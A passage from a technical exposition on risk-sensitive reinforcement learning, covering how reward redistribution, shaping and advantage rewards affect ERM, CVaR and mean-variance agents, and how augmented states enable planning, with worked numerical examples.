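| Rewards of the risky action | Expected return | ERM | CVaR | Mean-variance | Choice of the three risk-averse agents |
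|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Risky |
| 8 or 2 | 5 | 4.56 | 4.25 | 4.55 | Risky |
| 10 or 0 (original) | 5 | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.75 | Safe |
| 15 or −5 | 5 | 0.66 | 2.50 | 0 | Safe |

Replacing the original gamble with a certain 5 makes all three agents switch from the safe action, worth 4, to the risky one. But some redistributions, such as swapping the 10 and the 0 (x = −5), are harmless because they leave the return distribution unchanged.

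The CVaR formula also follows from the worst-case description of coherent risk measures, in which the probability of the worse result rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Redistribution preserves the mean only under the true probabilities. When the worse result has probability 0.625, the mean is 5 − 0.25|x|, which depends on x.

For the same reason, redistribution can mislead a risk-neutral agent that moves to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever two environments' transition probabilities differ, a redistribution that preserves the mean reward in the first can give it any value in the second. Suppose the probability of the good result rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With the original rewards, the risky action's mean rises from 5 to 6. With x = −50, the reward is −45 for the good result and 55 for the bad one. The mean is still 5 in the first environment but −5 in the second, so the agent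 would reject an action that had become more attractive.

### Storing only the mean reward

Many programs store a single reward for each state and action, even when the true reward depends on the next state. Storing the average reward over next states is a successor redistribution, so it preserves every expected return but not the risk.

Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study the effect of replacing random rewards with their means in a small inventory problem. A warehouse holds up to two units, which sell for 8 each. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit. If the warehouse is empty and the manager orders two units, the order costs 8 and sales bring in 16, 8 or 0, depending on demand. The reward is therefore 8, 0 or −8, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its mean is 0, which is also the reward for ordering nothing. Using the mean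 gives both decisions the same immediate reward and omits the possible loss of 8.

Ma and Yu estimated the distribution of returns for a manager who restocks to two units in every period, with γ = 0.95, and compared the estimates with simulations. The estimated cumulative probabilities were wrong by up to 0.145 with the averaged rewards and by up to 0.012 with the full rewards. Averaging the rewards also changed the best achievable probability of exceeding a given target return by up to 0.15. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (2016), an earlier paper by Ma and Yu, concludes that averaging the rewards can miss both the optimal policy and its value under value-at-risk.

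Averaging made returns look less variable in the inventory problem, but it can also make them look more variable. Suppose the first step gives 10 or 0 with equal chance, and the second gives 0 after a 10 and 10 after a 0. Without discounting, the total is always 10. If the program replaces the first reward with its mean of 5, that reward no longer offsets the second, and the total becomes 5 or 15. The value falls from 10 to 8.80 under ERM and to 8.75 under CVaR and penalised mean-variance, so all three agents would now prefer a certain 9 to these rewards.

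The simplest remedy is to store R(s, a, s′) in full. For algorithms that accept only one reward per state, Ma and Yu turn each transition into a state that records the previous state, the action, the next state and the reward, so each new state has a fixed reward. The agent receives the same sequence of rewards one step later, and dividing each reward by γ corrects for the delay. However, the number of states grows roughly with the square of the original number, multiplied by the numbers of actions and distinct rewards.

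#### Learned models of the environment

The same difficulty affects agents that plan with a learned model. A model is value-equivalent if it gives every policy the same expected return from every state as the real environment. A model with the true transitions and averaged rewards meets this condition. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that planning in value-equivalent models is reliable only for criteria that are increasing functions of the expected return. In their example, the return from the first of two actions is spread evenly between −2 and 2, but in the model it is always 0. A mean-variance agent that plans with the model is indifferent between the actions, although in the real environment it should always take the second.

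The resulting loss can be large. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.2 and −2.5 otherwise, so its mean is 0. A value-equivalent model can represent this gamble as a guaranteed payoff of 0. A CVaR agent at α = 0.8 that uses the model might then choose the gamble over an action that always returns 0, even though the gamble's true CVaR is −2.5.

Kastner and colleagues also show that a model works for any risk measure if it reproduces the whole return distribution of every policy. Learning such a model is impractical, so they propose matching a few chosen statistics. In three small environments, models that matched the first two moments of the return led to better CVaR at α = 0.5 than value-equivalent models did. In an option-trading task, adding a statistics-matching model to an existing algorithm improved CVaR at levels below about 0.8. These results support the approach, but matching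 two moments doesn't guarantee the correct CVaR, because distributions with the same mean and variance can have different CVaRs.

### Every change that keeps the risk-neutral optimum

A designer who needs to preserve only the risk-neutral optimal policies has more freedom. Skalse and colleagues call a change from R₁ to R₂ optimality-preserving if some function Ψ of states satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

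for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁.

These are provably the only reward changes that keep the set of optimal policies the same in a given environment. If the condition holds, the largest value of the left-hand side over all actions equals Ψ(s). This is the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function, so Ψ is the optimal value function for R₂. The actions that reach equality are therefore optimal under R₂, and they are the same actions that were optimal under R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function for R₂ can serve as Ψ.

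The condition also gives a recipe for new rewards. For any Ψ and any shortfalls d(s, a), zero for optimal actions and positive for the rest, choose rewards whose mean is

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S′)] − d(s, a).

The designer can spread this mean over the possible next states in any way. Potential-based shaping changes Ψ, keeps the original shortfalls and adds no redistribution.

Changing only the shortfalls can alter a risk-sensitive choice. In the running example, the safe action's shortfall is 1, because its reward is 4 and the risky action's mean is 5. Lowering the safe reward to 3.7 raises the shortfall to 1.3, and a risk-neutral agent still chooses the risky action. But the risky action is worth 3.80 to the ERM agent and 3.75 to the CVaR and mean-variance agents, so all three switch to it.

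### Rewarding each action by its advantage

The simplest choice in the recipe is to set Ψ to zero everywhere, keep the original shortfalls and give every next state the same reward. Each action's reward is then its optimal advantage,

A(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting optimally, and V*(s) is the highest Q* available in s. The advantage is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. In the running example, the risky action receives 0 whatever happens, and the safe action receives −1.

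With these rewards, ERM, CVaR and penalised mean-variance agents have the same optimal policies as a risk-neutral agent, for every β, α and λ.

To prove this for γ < 1, take any policy that is optimal for the risk-neutral agent. In the states it reaches, it takes only actions with zero advantage, so its return is 0 on every trajectory and its value is 0 under all three criteria. Any other policy sometimes takes an action with a negative advantage. Its return G is never positive, and it is negative with some positive probability. Its value is therefore below 0 under each criterion:

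- For ERM, exp(−βG) is at least 1 and sometimes greater. Its mean exceeds 1, the logarithm of that mean is positive, and multiplying by −1/β gives a negative value.
- For CVaR, the worst fraction α contains some negative returns and no positive ones, so its mean is negative.
- For penalised mean-variance, E[G] is negative, and subtracting λ Var[G] cannot raise it.

The proof requires only that the highest reward in every state is 0 and that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* proves the risk-neutral version, in which taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal whenever the highest reward in every state is 0.

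We can also reach the advantage reward in two steps, which separates the harmless part of the change from the harmful part. We first shape the original rewards with V* as the potential. In the example, V* is 5 at the start and 0 at the end, so every return falls by 5. The safe action now returns −1 and the risky one returns 5 or −5, and the risk-averse agents still choose the safe action. We then replace each shaped reward with its mean over next states. The risky action's 5 and −5 both become 0, so the agents switch to it. If transitions are deterministic, the second step changes nothing, and with a fixed start state the advantage reward is then a shaped version of the original.

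Advantage rewards are attractive because the agent can find the best action from the immediate reward alone. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended V* as a particularly good potential for this reason. In experiments from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Q-learning, a standard risk-neutral algorithm, learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards across 100 environments. Using advantage rewards to speed up a risk-averse agent's learning, however, would make the agent risk-neutral.

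### What this means for learned rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. If the demonstrator is risk-neutral and optimal, even unlimited demonstrations identify the reward only up to optimality-preserving changes. The advantage reward fits the demonstrations as well as the true reward does, and so do rewards that change the risky action's results to 5 and 5, or to 15 and −5. A risk-sensitive planner might choose differently under each of these rewards, and the demonstrations cannot distinguish between them.

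Observing a demonstrator who makes mistakes only partly identifies the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a known constant times its advantage. The frequency of each mistake then shows how far that action falls short of the best one. The reward is still determined only up to potential-based shaping and successor redistribution, so the spread of rewards across next states remains unknown.

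One way to remove the ambiguity is to allow only reward functions of the form R(s, a). The reward then cannot vary with the next state, so redistribution is impossible. But if the true reward depends on the next state, the fitted function returns an average, with the same loss of information as in the inventory problem. Adding states that record the outcome avoids this, provided the learner has data about those states.

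#### Comparing whole trajectories

Human comparisons of complete trajectories can supply the missing information. Suppose a person sees two trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ and prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−b(G₁ − G₂))),

where b measures how reliably the person picks the higher return. The logarithm of the odds equals b(G₁ − G₂). If the learner knows b, dividing by it gives the exact difference between the two returns. With b = 0.1, for example, a person prefers a return of 10 to a return of 4 about 65% of the time. The log odds are 0.6, so the difference is 6.

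Enough such comparisons determine every return up to one common constant. This explains the earlier result of Skalse and colleagues that these comparisons identify the reward up to k-initial shaping and changes to rewards on unreachable transitions. That is enough for all three risk-sensitive criteria. Because the person compares finished trajectories rather than gambles, their attitude to risk need not affect the answers.

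If b is unknown, so is the scale of the returns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* leaves b out of its preference model because changing b has the same effect as scaling the reward. That simplification is unsafe for ERM and penalised mean-variance, since scaling the reward can change which policy is optimal under them.

Suppose the true b is 0.1 and the learner assumes it is 1. The learned returns are then 0.4 for the safe action and 1 or 0 for the risky one, which are one-tenth of the true returns apart from a constant. The CVaR agent values the risky action at 0.375 and correctly chooses the safe one. The ERM agent with β = 0.1 and the mean-variance agent with λ = 0.05 both value the risky action at 0.488 and wrongly choose it. Knowing the true difference between any two unequal returns would determine the scale.

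Errors in the comparisons are useful because they give information about how much the returns differ. A person who always picks the trajectory with the higher return reveals only the order of the trajectories. That order is not enough to determine a CVaR agent's choice, which switched in the earlier example when the return of 10 became 11.

#### When people judge decisions instead of outcomes

The guarantee for trajectory comparisons assumes that people judge each trajectory by its return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* argues that they more often judge the quality of the decisions, and models this with regret, the sum of the shortfalls of the actions taken. The two judgements can differ when luck affects the return. If the risky action happens to return 0, a person who judges by return tends to prefer the safe trajectory, which returned 4. A person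 who judges by regret tends to prefer the risky trajectory, because the risky action has no regret and the safe one has a regret of 1.

An algorithm that assumes people judge returns will then learn an approximation of the advantage and treat it as a reward. The paper suggests that the reward models used to fine-tune ChatGPT and several other language models can be interpreted this way. If the approximation were exact, making the planner risk-averse would have no effect, because every risk-neutral optimal policy would return exactly 0.

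The regret model measures shortfalls in expected return. A risk-averse person might instead judge the safe action better. Using ERM at β = 0.1, they would assign a shortfall of 0 to the safe action and 0.20 to the risky one. The learned rewards would then lead every planner, even a risk-neutral one, to choose the safe action, because the person's attitude to risk was built into the rewards during learning.

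In practice, the learned function has errors, so its highest value is not exactly 0 in every state. Even the best policy's return then varies with the states it visits, and a risk-averse planner may avoid some states only because of these errors. Subtracting the highest value in each state would solve this problem, but the paper advises against it because the subtraction could change the optimal policies if people had in fact judged returns.

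### The missing characterisation for risk-sensitive agents

Nobody appears to have published an equally complete description of the reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a fixed environment for static ERM, CVaR or penalised mean-variance. Skalse and colleagues leave risk-sensitive objectives to future work. Skalse and Abate extend the analysis of inferred rewards, but only for demonstrators that are optimal or noisily optimal under expected return. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) applies the same framework to other ways of discounting. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) studies risk-averse agents, but its goal is to identify an agent's risk aversion from a finite list of candidates by placing the agent in a series of specially designed environments.

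For nested ERM and nested CVaR, the proof for expected return carries over with one substitution. If each policy picks a single action in every state and γ < 1, a change preserves the optimal policies exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

ρ( R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′) ) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Here ρ is the one-step criterion. Because ρ is monotone and translation invariant, the optimality equation again has only one solution, and the rest of the argument is the same.

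The nested condition also allows some changes that the expected-return condition does not, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other. In the one-decision example, replacing the risky action's reward of 10 or 0 with a certain 3.80 leaves the ERM agent at β = 0.1 still choosing the safe action, but makes a risk-neutral agent switch from the risky action to the safe one.

Static criteria are harder to characterise because the best action in a state can depend on the time, the rewards received so far, or what would have happened under other outcomes. In the earlier coin example, changing only the reward for heads altered the CVaR agent's best action after tails. A condition that checks one state and action at a time cannot capture this, so a full characterisation would have to use augmented states or compare whole policies.

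Some reward changes preserve optimal policies even though they are not combinations of the known safe changes, shaping and scaling. Swapping the rewards of the risky action's two equally likely results is safe under all three static criteria, and capping returns at a high enough level is safe under CVaR.

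## How shift and scale invariance determine planning under discounting

How a static criterion responds to shifts and scaling largely determines what an agent has to remember besides the current state.

Planning algorithms usually work backwards. They find the best action at the last step, use its value to find the best action one step earlier, and so on. This works only if the best continuation from a state is the same however the agent got there. At step t, the return splits into

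G = C_t + γᵗG_t,

where C_t is the discounted total of past rewards and G_t is the return from step t onwards, in that step's units. Past rewards shift the remaining return, and discounting scales it. A planner that compares continuations by G_t alone needs a criterion whose ranking survives both changes. The ranking within one branch of the future must also not depend on what happens in the other branches.

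| Criterion | Survives shifts | Survives scaling | Branches separate | The optimal action can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes | State |
| ERM | Yes | No | Yes | State and time |
| EVaR | Yes | Yes | No | State and time |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | No | State and past reward |
| Penalised mean-variance | Yes | No | No | State and past reward |

A continuous criterion that treats branches separately is an expected utility, and only linear utility gives rankings that don't change under either shifts or scaling. Expected return is therefore the only continuous criterion that lets a planner with discounted rewards choose actions from the state alone. A table of risk measures in Hau and colleagues indicates that the worst possible return also treats branches separately and is invariant to shifts and scaling, but it isn't continuous, because an outcome of tiny probability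 can determine it.

### ERM: past reward drops out, but time matters

Because a constant shift moves ERM one for one and scaling changes its risk aversion, an agent at step t faces

ERM_β(C_t + γᵗG_t) = C_t + γᵗ ERM_{βγᵗ}(G_t).

The past reward C_t is the same for every continuation, so it does not affect their ranking. The risk level for the remaining return is βγᵗ, which falls at every step.

Hau and colleagues turn this into a planning method. ERM has the tower property: taking the ERM of each branch first, and then the ERM of the results, gives the ERM of the whole. Combined with the scaling identity, this yields

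v_t(s) = max over a of ERM_{βγᵗ}( r(s, a) + γv_{t+1}(S′) ),

which a planner can solve from the last step to the first. The resulting policy depends on the state and the time, and it needs neither randomisation nor a record of past rewards.

Suppose the agent faces the safe-or-risky choice at three successive steps, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The planner starts at the bottom of this table and works up.

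| Step | Risk level | Safe action | Risky action | Choice | Value from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 4 | 3.80 | Safe | 4 + 0.9 × 7.61 = 10.85 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 4 | 3.91 | Safe | 4 + 0.9 × 4.01 = 7.61 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 4 | 4.01 | Risky | 4.01 |

The choice changes at step 2 because the risk level has dropped below the threshold of about 0.082. The last gamble pays only 8.1 or 0 when discounted to the start, so it carries less risk.

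If the choice repeats forever, the best policy takes the safe action twice and the risky one from then on, which gives an ERM of 43.85. Always taking the risky action gives 43.57, and always taking the safe one gives 40. No stationary policy is optimal, however long the task. A nested ERM agent that applies β = 0.1 at every step always takes the safe action and gets 40.

Hau and colleagues measured how much ignoring the falling risk level lowers EVaR. Their planner solves the ERM problem for a grid of β values and keeps the policy with the best EVaR. This works because an EVaR-optimal policy is also ERM-optimal at some β, provided the supremum over β is attained. For the same reason, optimizing EVaR requires only the state and the time. They compared this planner with a version that held β fixed over time on five standard test problems, at an EVaR level that corresponds to α = 0.1 here. The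 fixed version had a lower EVaR on all five. The gap was small in two inventory problems (67.4 against 64.6, and 189 against 188) but large in a river-crossing problem (303 against 217).

#### How long the policy has to keep changing

The risk level βγᵗ never reaches zero, so an exact plan for an endless task would need infinitely many steps. Hau and colleagues plan exactly for T steps and then switch to the risk-neutral optimal policy. Their bound on the loss is

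βγ²ᵀΔ²/8,

where Δ is the range of possible returns. One factor of γᵀ comes from discounting the later rewards and the other from the lower risk level. Following an arbitrary policy after step T gives a loss proportional to γᵀ, which takes about twice as many planned steps to reach the same accuracy.

For the endless safe-or-risky choice, Δ is 100, and the bound guarantees a loss below 0.01 from T = 45. In fact, T = 2 is enough, because the optimal policy takes the risky action from then on, as the risk-neutral policy always does. Shrinking the rewards alone reduces the Δ² in the bound but also changes the objective, and raising β to compensate leaves the relative error unchanged.

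Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, reach a similar conclusion by other methods, adapting value iteration, linear programming and policy iteration to exponential utility. For value iteration, they prove that a policy can change over the first N steps, follow any fixed rule afterwards, and still come within ε of the optimum, where N grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. They credit Jaquette with first noticing that discounted exponential utility may have no stationary optimal policy.

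The 2023 bound of Hau and colleagues already determines a sufficient planning length, although Zhang and colleagues believe their stopping conditions are the first for this problem. Zhang and colleagues' ε limits error in the expected exponential, whereas the older bound limits error in ERM. If we convert rewards to costs by subtracting them from 10, keeping the ERM loss below 0.01 in the endless example takes about 130 steps under the newer condition and 45 under the older one. Much of the difference arises because the newer condition allows any rule after step N.

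Zhang and colleagues use γ for risk and β for discounting. They call γ > 0 risk-seeking, but minimising the average of exp(γ × cost) then penalises high costs more than proportionally, which is usually called risk aversion.

### Without discounting, ERM needs no clock

At γ = 1 the risk level stays at β, so there is no longer a reason to change the policy over time. Su and colleagues prove that undiscounted ERM and EVaR have stationary optimal policies in transient MDPs, where every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. Rewards may be positive, negative or mixed. The ERM result also requires the optimal value to be finite, which transience alone doesn't guarantee.

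Risk-neutral planners often treat a discount factor of γ as a probability 1 − γ that the task ends after each step. Su and colleagues warn against this reading for risk-averse agents. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9 and no random ending, the return is −10, and so is its ERM at every β. If the task has no discounting but ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the expected return is still −10, but the return varies with the length of the episode. Its ERM is −30.3 at β = 0.1 and minus infinity at β = 0.11, where the exponential weight on long episodes grows faster with length than their probability falls.

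Choosing between discounting and random termination is therefore part of specifying the objective. If a designer substitutes discounting for random termination, an ERM agent ignores the risk of a long episode and becomes less cautious about later gambles.

### Why CVaR does not decompose over time

Shifting every trajectory's return by the same constant, or scaling all returns by the same positive factor, doesn't change how CVaR ranks policies. This isn't enough for backward planning, because past rewards differ between trajectories. ERM can handle these differences because each branch contributes its own term to the expected exponential. Under CVaR, a branch's contribution depends on the other branches, because CVaR averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes across all of them.

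Suppose the agent first receives 20 or 0 on a fair coin flip. After either outcome, it chooses between the safe and the risky action. There is no discounting, and α = 0.8.

| Policy | CVaR |
|---|---|
| Always safe | 11.50 |
| Always risky | 11.25 |
| Risky only after 20 | 10.63 |
| Risky only after 0 | 12.13 |

The best policy takes the risky action after a 0 and the safe action after a 20, although the two situations are identical from then on. After a 0, every possible total is in the worst 80%, so only the mean matters, and the risky action has the higher mean. After a 20, only the worst 60% of results count, and their mean is 1.67 for the risky action and 4 for the safe one. A planner that applies CVaR at 0.8 to the remaining reward would choose the safe action in both cases, giving the total reward a CVaR of 11.50.

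The two branches thus have effective levels of 1 and 0.6, which average to 0.8. In 2015 Chow and colleagues built a planner that stores this level instead of past reward. According to Hau and colleagues, this planner evaluates a fixed policy correctly but overestimates the optimal value, so it can choose the wrong policy. On Hau and colleagues' five test problems, the 2015 planner took between 15 seconds and 13 minutes, while their own EVaR planner took less than 7 seconds on each. The EVaR planner's policies also had higher CVaR on four of the five problems.

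### Tracking the distance to a target

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, solved the static problem exactly with an inner search over policies and an outer search over the target η. For a fixed η, the agent minimises the expected amount by which its return falls below η. This is an expected-utility problem whose utility function has separate branches above and below the target.

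In the coin example, the best target η is 24. After a reward of 20, the agent is 4 short, and the safe action is certain to close the gap. After a reward of 0, it is 24 short and can't reach the target, so each extra unit of reward is equally useful and the agent maximises the mean.

With discounting, the planner stores

z_t = (C_t − η)/γᵗ,

which is the distance b_t from the discussion of shaping, with its sign reversed. It starts at −η, and a negative z means that the agent is short. After a reward r it becomes

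z′ = (r + z)/γ.

Dividing by γ converts the distance into the next step's units, where rewards are worth less. At γ = 0.5, an agent that is 4 short and receives 1 is still 3 short, so it needs 6 from the next step.

Scale invariance makes this sufficient. Let x₋ be the shortfall of x below zero, so that x₋ = max(−x, 0). If G′ is the return from the next step onwards, then G + z = γ(G′ + z′), and

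(G + z)₋ = γ(G′ + z′)₋.

The agent faces the same problem at each step, scaled by γ. If it knows the state and z, it doesn't need to know the time or the rest of the history.

#### Planning with no rewards at all

The best value for a given z, v(s, z), is the highest achievable average of −(G + z)₋. It satisfies the equation

v(s, z) = max over a of γ E[ v(S′, (r + z)/γ) ].

This equation has no reward term. The original rewards only change z, and the agent gets feedback on its performance only when the task ends, so it gets none in a task that never ends.

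Muni and colleagues prove that the only bounded solution is zero everywhere. Zero satisfies the equation, and each application of the right-hand side shrinks any other bounded function by a factor of γ. A planner that starts from zero therefore stays at zero and rates all actions as equal. The correct solution also satisfies the equation but is unbounded. For example, if the agent is 1000 short and can't catch up, v is −1000 plus the best expected return.

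Bäuerle and Ott avoid the problem by restricting the search to a special class of unbounded functions. Muni and colleagues point out that this restriction is hard to enforce when a neural network or a learning algorithm represents the value.

### Paying the agent as the shortfall changes

Muni and colleagues instead work with v(s, z) + z₋, which measures how much the agent can reduce its current shortfall. This function is bounded by r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward. The planning equation now contains a reward at every step:

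r̃ = z₋ − (r + z)₋.

The new reward counts only the part of r that changes the shortfall. An agent that is 4 short of the target and receives 10 gets a reward of 4, and an agent that is 2 above the target and loses 3 gets −1. With this reward, the right-hand side is a contraction on bounded functions, so repeated updates converge to the correct solution from any bounded starting point.

In the one-decision example at α = 0.8, the inner problem at z = −4 gives the safe action an expected new reward of 4 and the risky action 2. At z = −10 the values are 4 and 5, so the preferred action depends on the target. The outer search maximises

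v̄(s₀, z)/α − z − z₋/α,

where v̄ is the new value function. This is 4 at z = −4 and 3.75 at z = −10. The search settles on the first target and the safe action, in agreement with the direct calculation of CVaR.

#### The new reward is potential-based shaping

Take the potential Φ(s, z) = −z₋ on the augmented state. Because γ(x/γ)₋ = x₋,

γΦ(s′, z′) − Φ(s, z) = −γ((r + z)/γ)₋ + z₋ = z₋ − (r + z)₋.

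This is exactly the new reward. Muni and colleagues obtain it by adding and subtracting z₋ in the CVaR formula. They don't mention potentials, but their method amounts to shaping an environment that has no rewards.

Shaping normally leaves the ranking of policies alone, so shaping a reward of zero should give every policy the same return. Here the leftover final term prevents that. The discounted shaping rewards over T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T, z_T) − Φ(s₀, z₀). Since γᵀz_T = C_T + z₀, this equals

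−(C_T + z₀)₋ + (z₀)₋.

As T grows, C_T approaches the return G, and the first term becomes the objective. The second term is the same for every policy. The final term does not vanish, because the potential is unbounded and z can grow exactly as fast as discounting shrinks the potential. In the earlier example of an agent walking right forever, a nonvanishing final term distorted the task, but here it contains the whole objective.

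Muni and colleagues work through a trajectory that confirms the sum. With γ = 0.5, a starting z of 0 and zero reward after the third step:

| Step | Original reward | z before | z after | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 |

The original return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which is 0.25 short of the target. The discounted new rewards are 0, −0.5 and 0.25, which also sum to −0.25. From step 3 on, z doubles at every step while the discount factor halves, so the discounted potential stays at −0.25.

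Setting the potential to zero in terminal states, as is usually advised, would break this method. The final transition would add back the remaining shortfall, so every policy would receive the same total, (z₀)₋, and the planner again could not rank the actions. Treating the end of an episode as an absorbing state with zero reward avoids this, because z keeps growing and the shortfall is never added back.

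The new reward is also the discounted form of the reward used in return capping, with η as the cap. Mead and colleagues estimate one cap during training, while the augmented planner solves the problem for every possible target and then chooses among them.

#### Storing z on a grid

Because z is continuous, a program that uses tables has to round it. Muni and colleagues first show that the program doesn't need values of z beyond ±r_max/(1 − γ). Above this range, the agent can never fall short of the target, so its actions don't matter. Below it, the agent can never reach the target, so it acts like a risk-neutral agent.

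The method then rounds z up or down to a uniform grid with spacing Δ. For non-positive rewards, rounding down gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding up gives an upper bound. The policy from the lower bound falls short of the best CVaR by at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). The sign restriction matters little in a never-ending task, because the designer can subtract a constant from every step's reward, and the resulting shift in return doesn't change how policies rank by CVaR.

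The learning version of the algorithm updates the estimate for every z on the grid from a single observed transition, because z changes deterministically once the reward is known. One training run covers all levels α.

#### The gridworld experiment

Muni and colleagues tested both versions on a four-by-five grid in which a robot travels to a goal past a crater. Each step costs 1, or 10 in a crater cell. The robot fails to move as intended a quarter of the time, and γ is 0.9. They used 5,000 values of z and ten random seeds, trained the learning version for 75,000 episodes, and evaluated the policy for each α on 10,000 trajectories.

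As α fell, the worst returns became less severe and the robot entered the crater less often. At small α, both the planning and learning versions had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. Between α = 0.5 and 0.6, the preferred route changed from a corridor along the bottom to a longer, safer route. The two versions agreed closely except in that range of α, where the learned results varied more. Finer grids brought the upper and lower bounds together, as the theory predicts.

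The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results at low α. The grid spacing was about 0.044, so the bound on the loss is roughly 0.4 at α = 1 but 40 at α = 0.01, in a task where returns can't fall below −100. The experiment supports the method's correctness in one small environment. It doesn't measure how much the new reward speeds up learning, because it compares the method only with a risk-neutral policy, not with the zero-reward formulation or return capping.

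### Mean-variance planning

Penalised mean-variance fails the scaling test, as ERM does, and its branches interact, as CVaR's do. The variance of a return is the average variance within the branches plus the variance of the branches' means, and the second term links otherwise unrelated decisions in different branches.

In the original coin example, heads gives a reward of 20 and only tails leads to a choice. The risky action adds 12.5 to the average variance within the branches, but its mean of 5 is closer to 20 than the safe action's 4, which reduces the variance between branches from 64 to 56.25. The total variance therefore rises by only 4.75, and at λ = 0.05 the 0.5 increase in mean return outweighs the added variance. After tails alone, the same action would add 25 to the variance and only 1 to the mean.

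Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derived formulas for the variance of a fixed policy's return and discussed the obstacles to using them for optimisation. The variance of a given policy's return is easy to compute, but a change that improves one part of a policy may make the whole policy worse.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the highest mean under a cap on the variance is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for all cases is likely to exist. A small construction shows where such hardness comes from, even with a penalty in place of a cap. Suppose heads pays 30, and on tails the agent passes a row of items with different rewards and may take or skip each one. If its total on tails is X, the penalised value at λ = 0.05 is

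30 + (X − 30)/2 − (X − 30)²/80.

This is highest at X = 50. To check whether that maximum is achievable, the planner must determine whether some of the items add up to exactly 50. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard for long lists of large numbers. ERM and CVaR agents avoid this particular problem because their criteria are monotone, so taking every item with a positive reward is optimal.

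For moderate problems, a stored total works here too, as in Xia and Yu's algorithm. With a fixed centre y, completing the square gives

G − λ(G − y)² = −λ(G − τ)² + y + 1/(4λ), where τ = y + 1/(2λ).

The agent therefore minimises the expected squared distance between its return and a target τ, and an outer search finds y. In discounted tasks, it can store (C_t − τ)/γᵗ, just as a CVaR agent stores its distance to η. Multiplying every distance by γ multiplies the squared distances by γ², which doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the agent again doesn't need to track the time step.

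At λ = 0.05, τ is 10 above the centre y. In the coin example the best y is 12.5, so τ is 22.5, and after tails the agent is 22.5 short of it. The expected squared distance from τ is then 342.25 for the safe action and 331.25 for the risky one, which confirms that the risky action is better.

### Which criteria an augmented state can handle

The same identity underlies both methods. With z as the stored distance,

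z + G = γ(z′ + G′).

Storing z accounts for the shift from past rewards, so a criterion applied to z + G need not be shift-invariant. Its ranking must still stay the same when z + G is multiplied by γ, and it must still be possible to optimize each branch separately.

Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) study this question for general criteria in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Their planner tracks whole return distributions on a state augmented with a record of past rewards. They place the same two kinds of conditions on the criterion, plus a continuity condition for endless tasks.

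Shortfall below zero and squared distance from zero each meet both conditions. Static CVaR and penalised mean-variance don't, because their branches interact, but an outer search over a target reduces them to criteria that do. The exponential utility behind ERM has separate branches but fails the scaling condition, so the policy must still track time even if it stores past reward.

### Why a new reward on the original states is not enough

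A risk-sensitive criterion often cannot be replaced by giving a risk-neutral planner a modified reward on the original states. For any bounded reward of the form R(s, a, s′) and any γ below 1, a risk-neutral agent has at least one stationary optimal policy. In the endless safe-or-risky choice, every optimal policy for the ERM agent takes the safe action twice and then the risky one forever, so none is stationary. Therefore, no such reward can have the same set of optimal policies.

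The coin example in which a choice follows both results rules out such a reward for CVaR. If both results lead to the same state, a risk-neutral agent always has an optimal policy that ignores which result occurred, but the CVaR agent's best policy must gamble after a 0 and play safe after a 20. Skalse and Abate conclude more generally in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward function on ordinary states cannot express most risk-sensitive objectives.

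These results still allow rewards on augmented states. The shortfall reward of Muni and colleagues reproduces the CVaR problem for any fixed target once the state includes z. For discounted ERM, adding the time to the state is enough to reproduce the optimal policies. The designer can penalise each action by how far its ERM value falls below the best action's at that state and time, and a risk-neutral agent will then avoid every inferior action. Undiscounted ERM doesn't need the time, so such a reward exists on the original states in the tasks that Su and colleagues study. But computing these penalties requires the optimal ERM values, so the designer must solve the risk-sensitive problem first.
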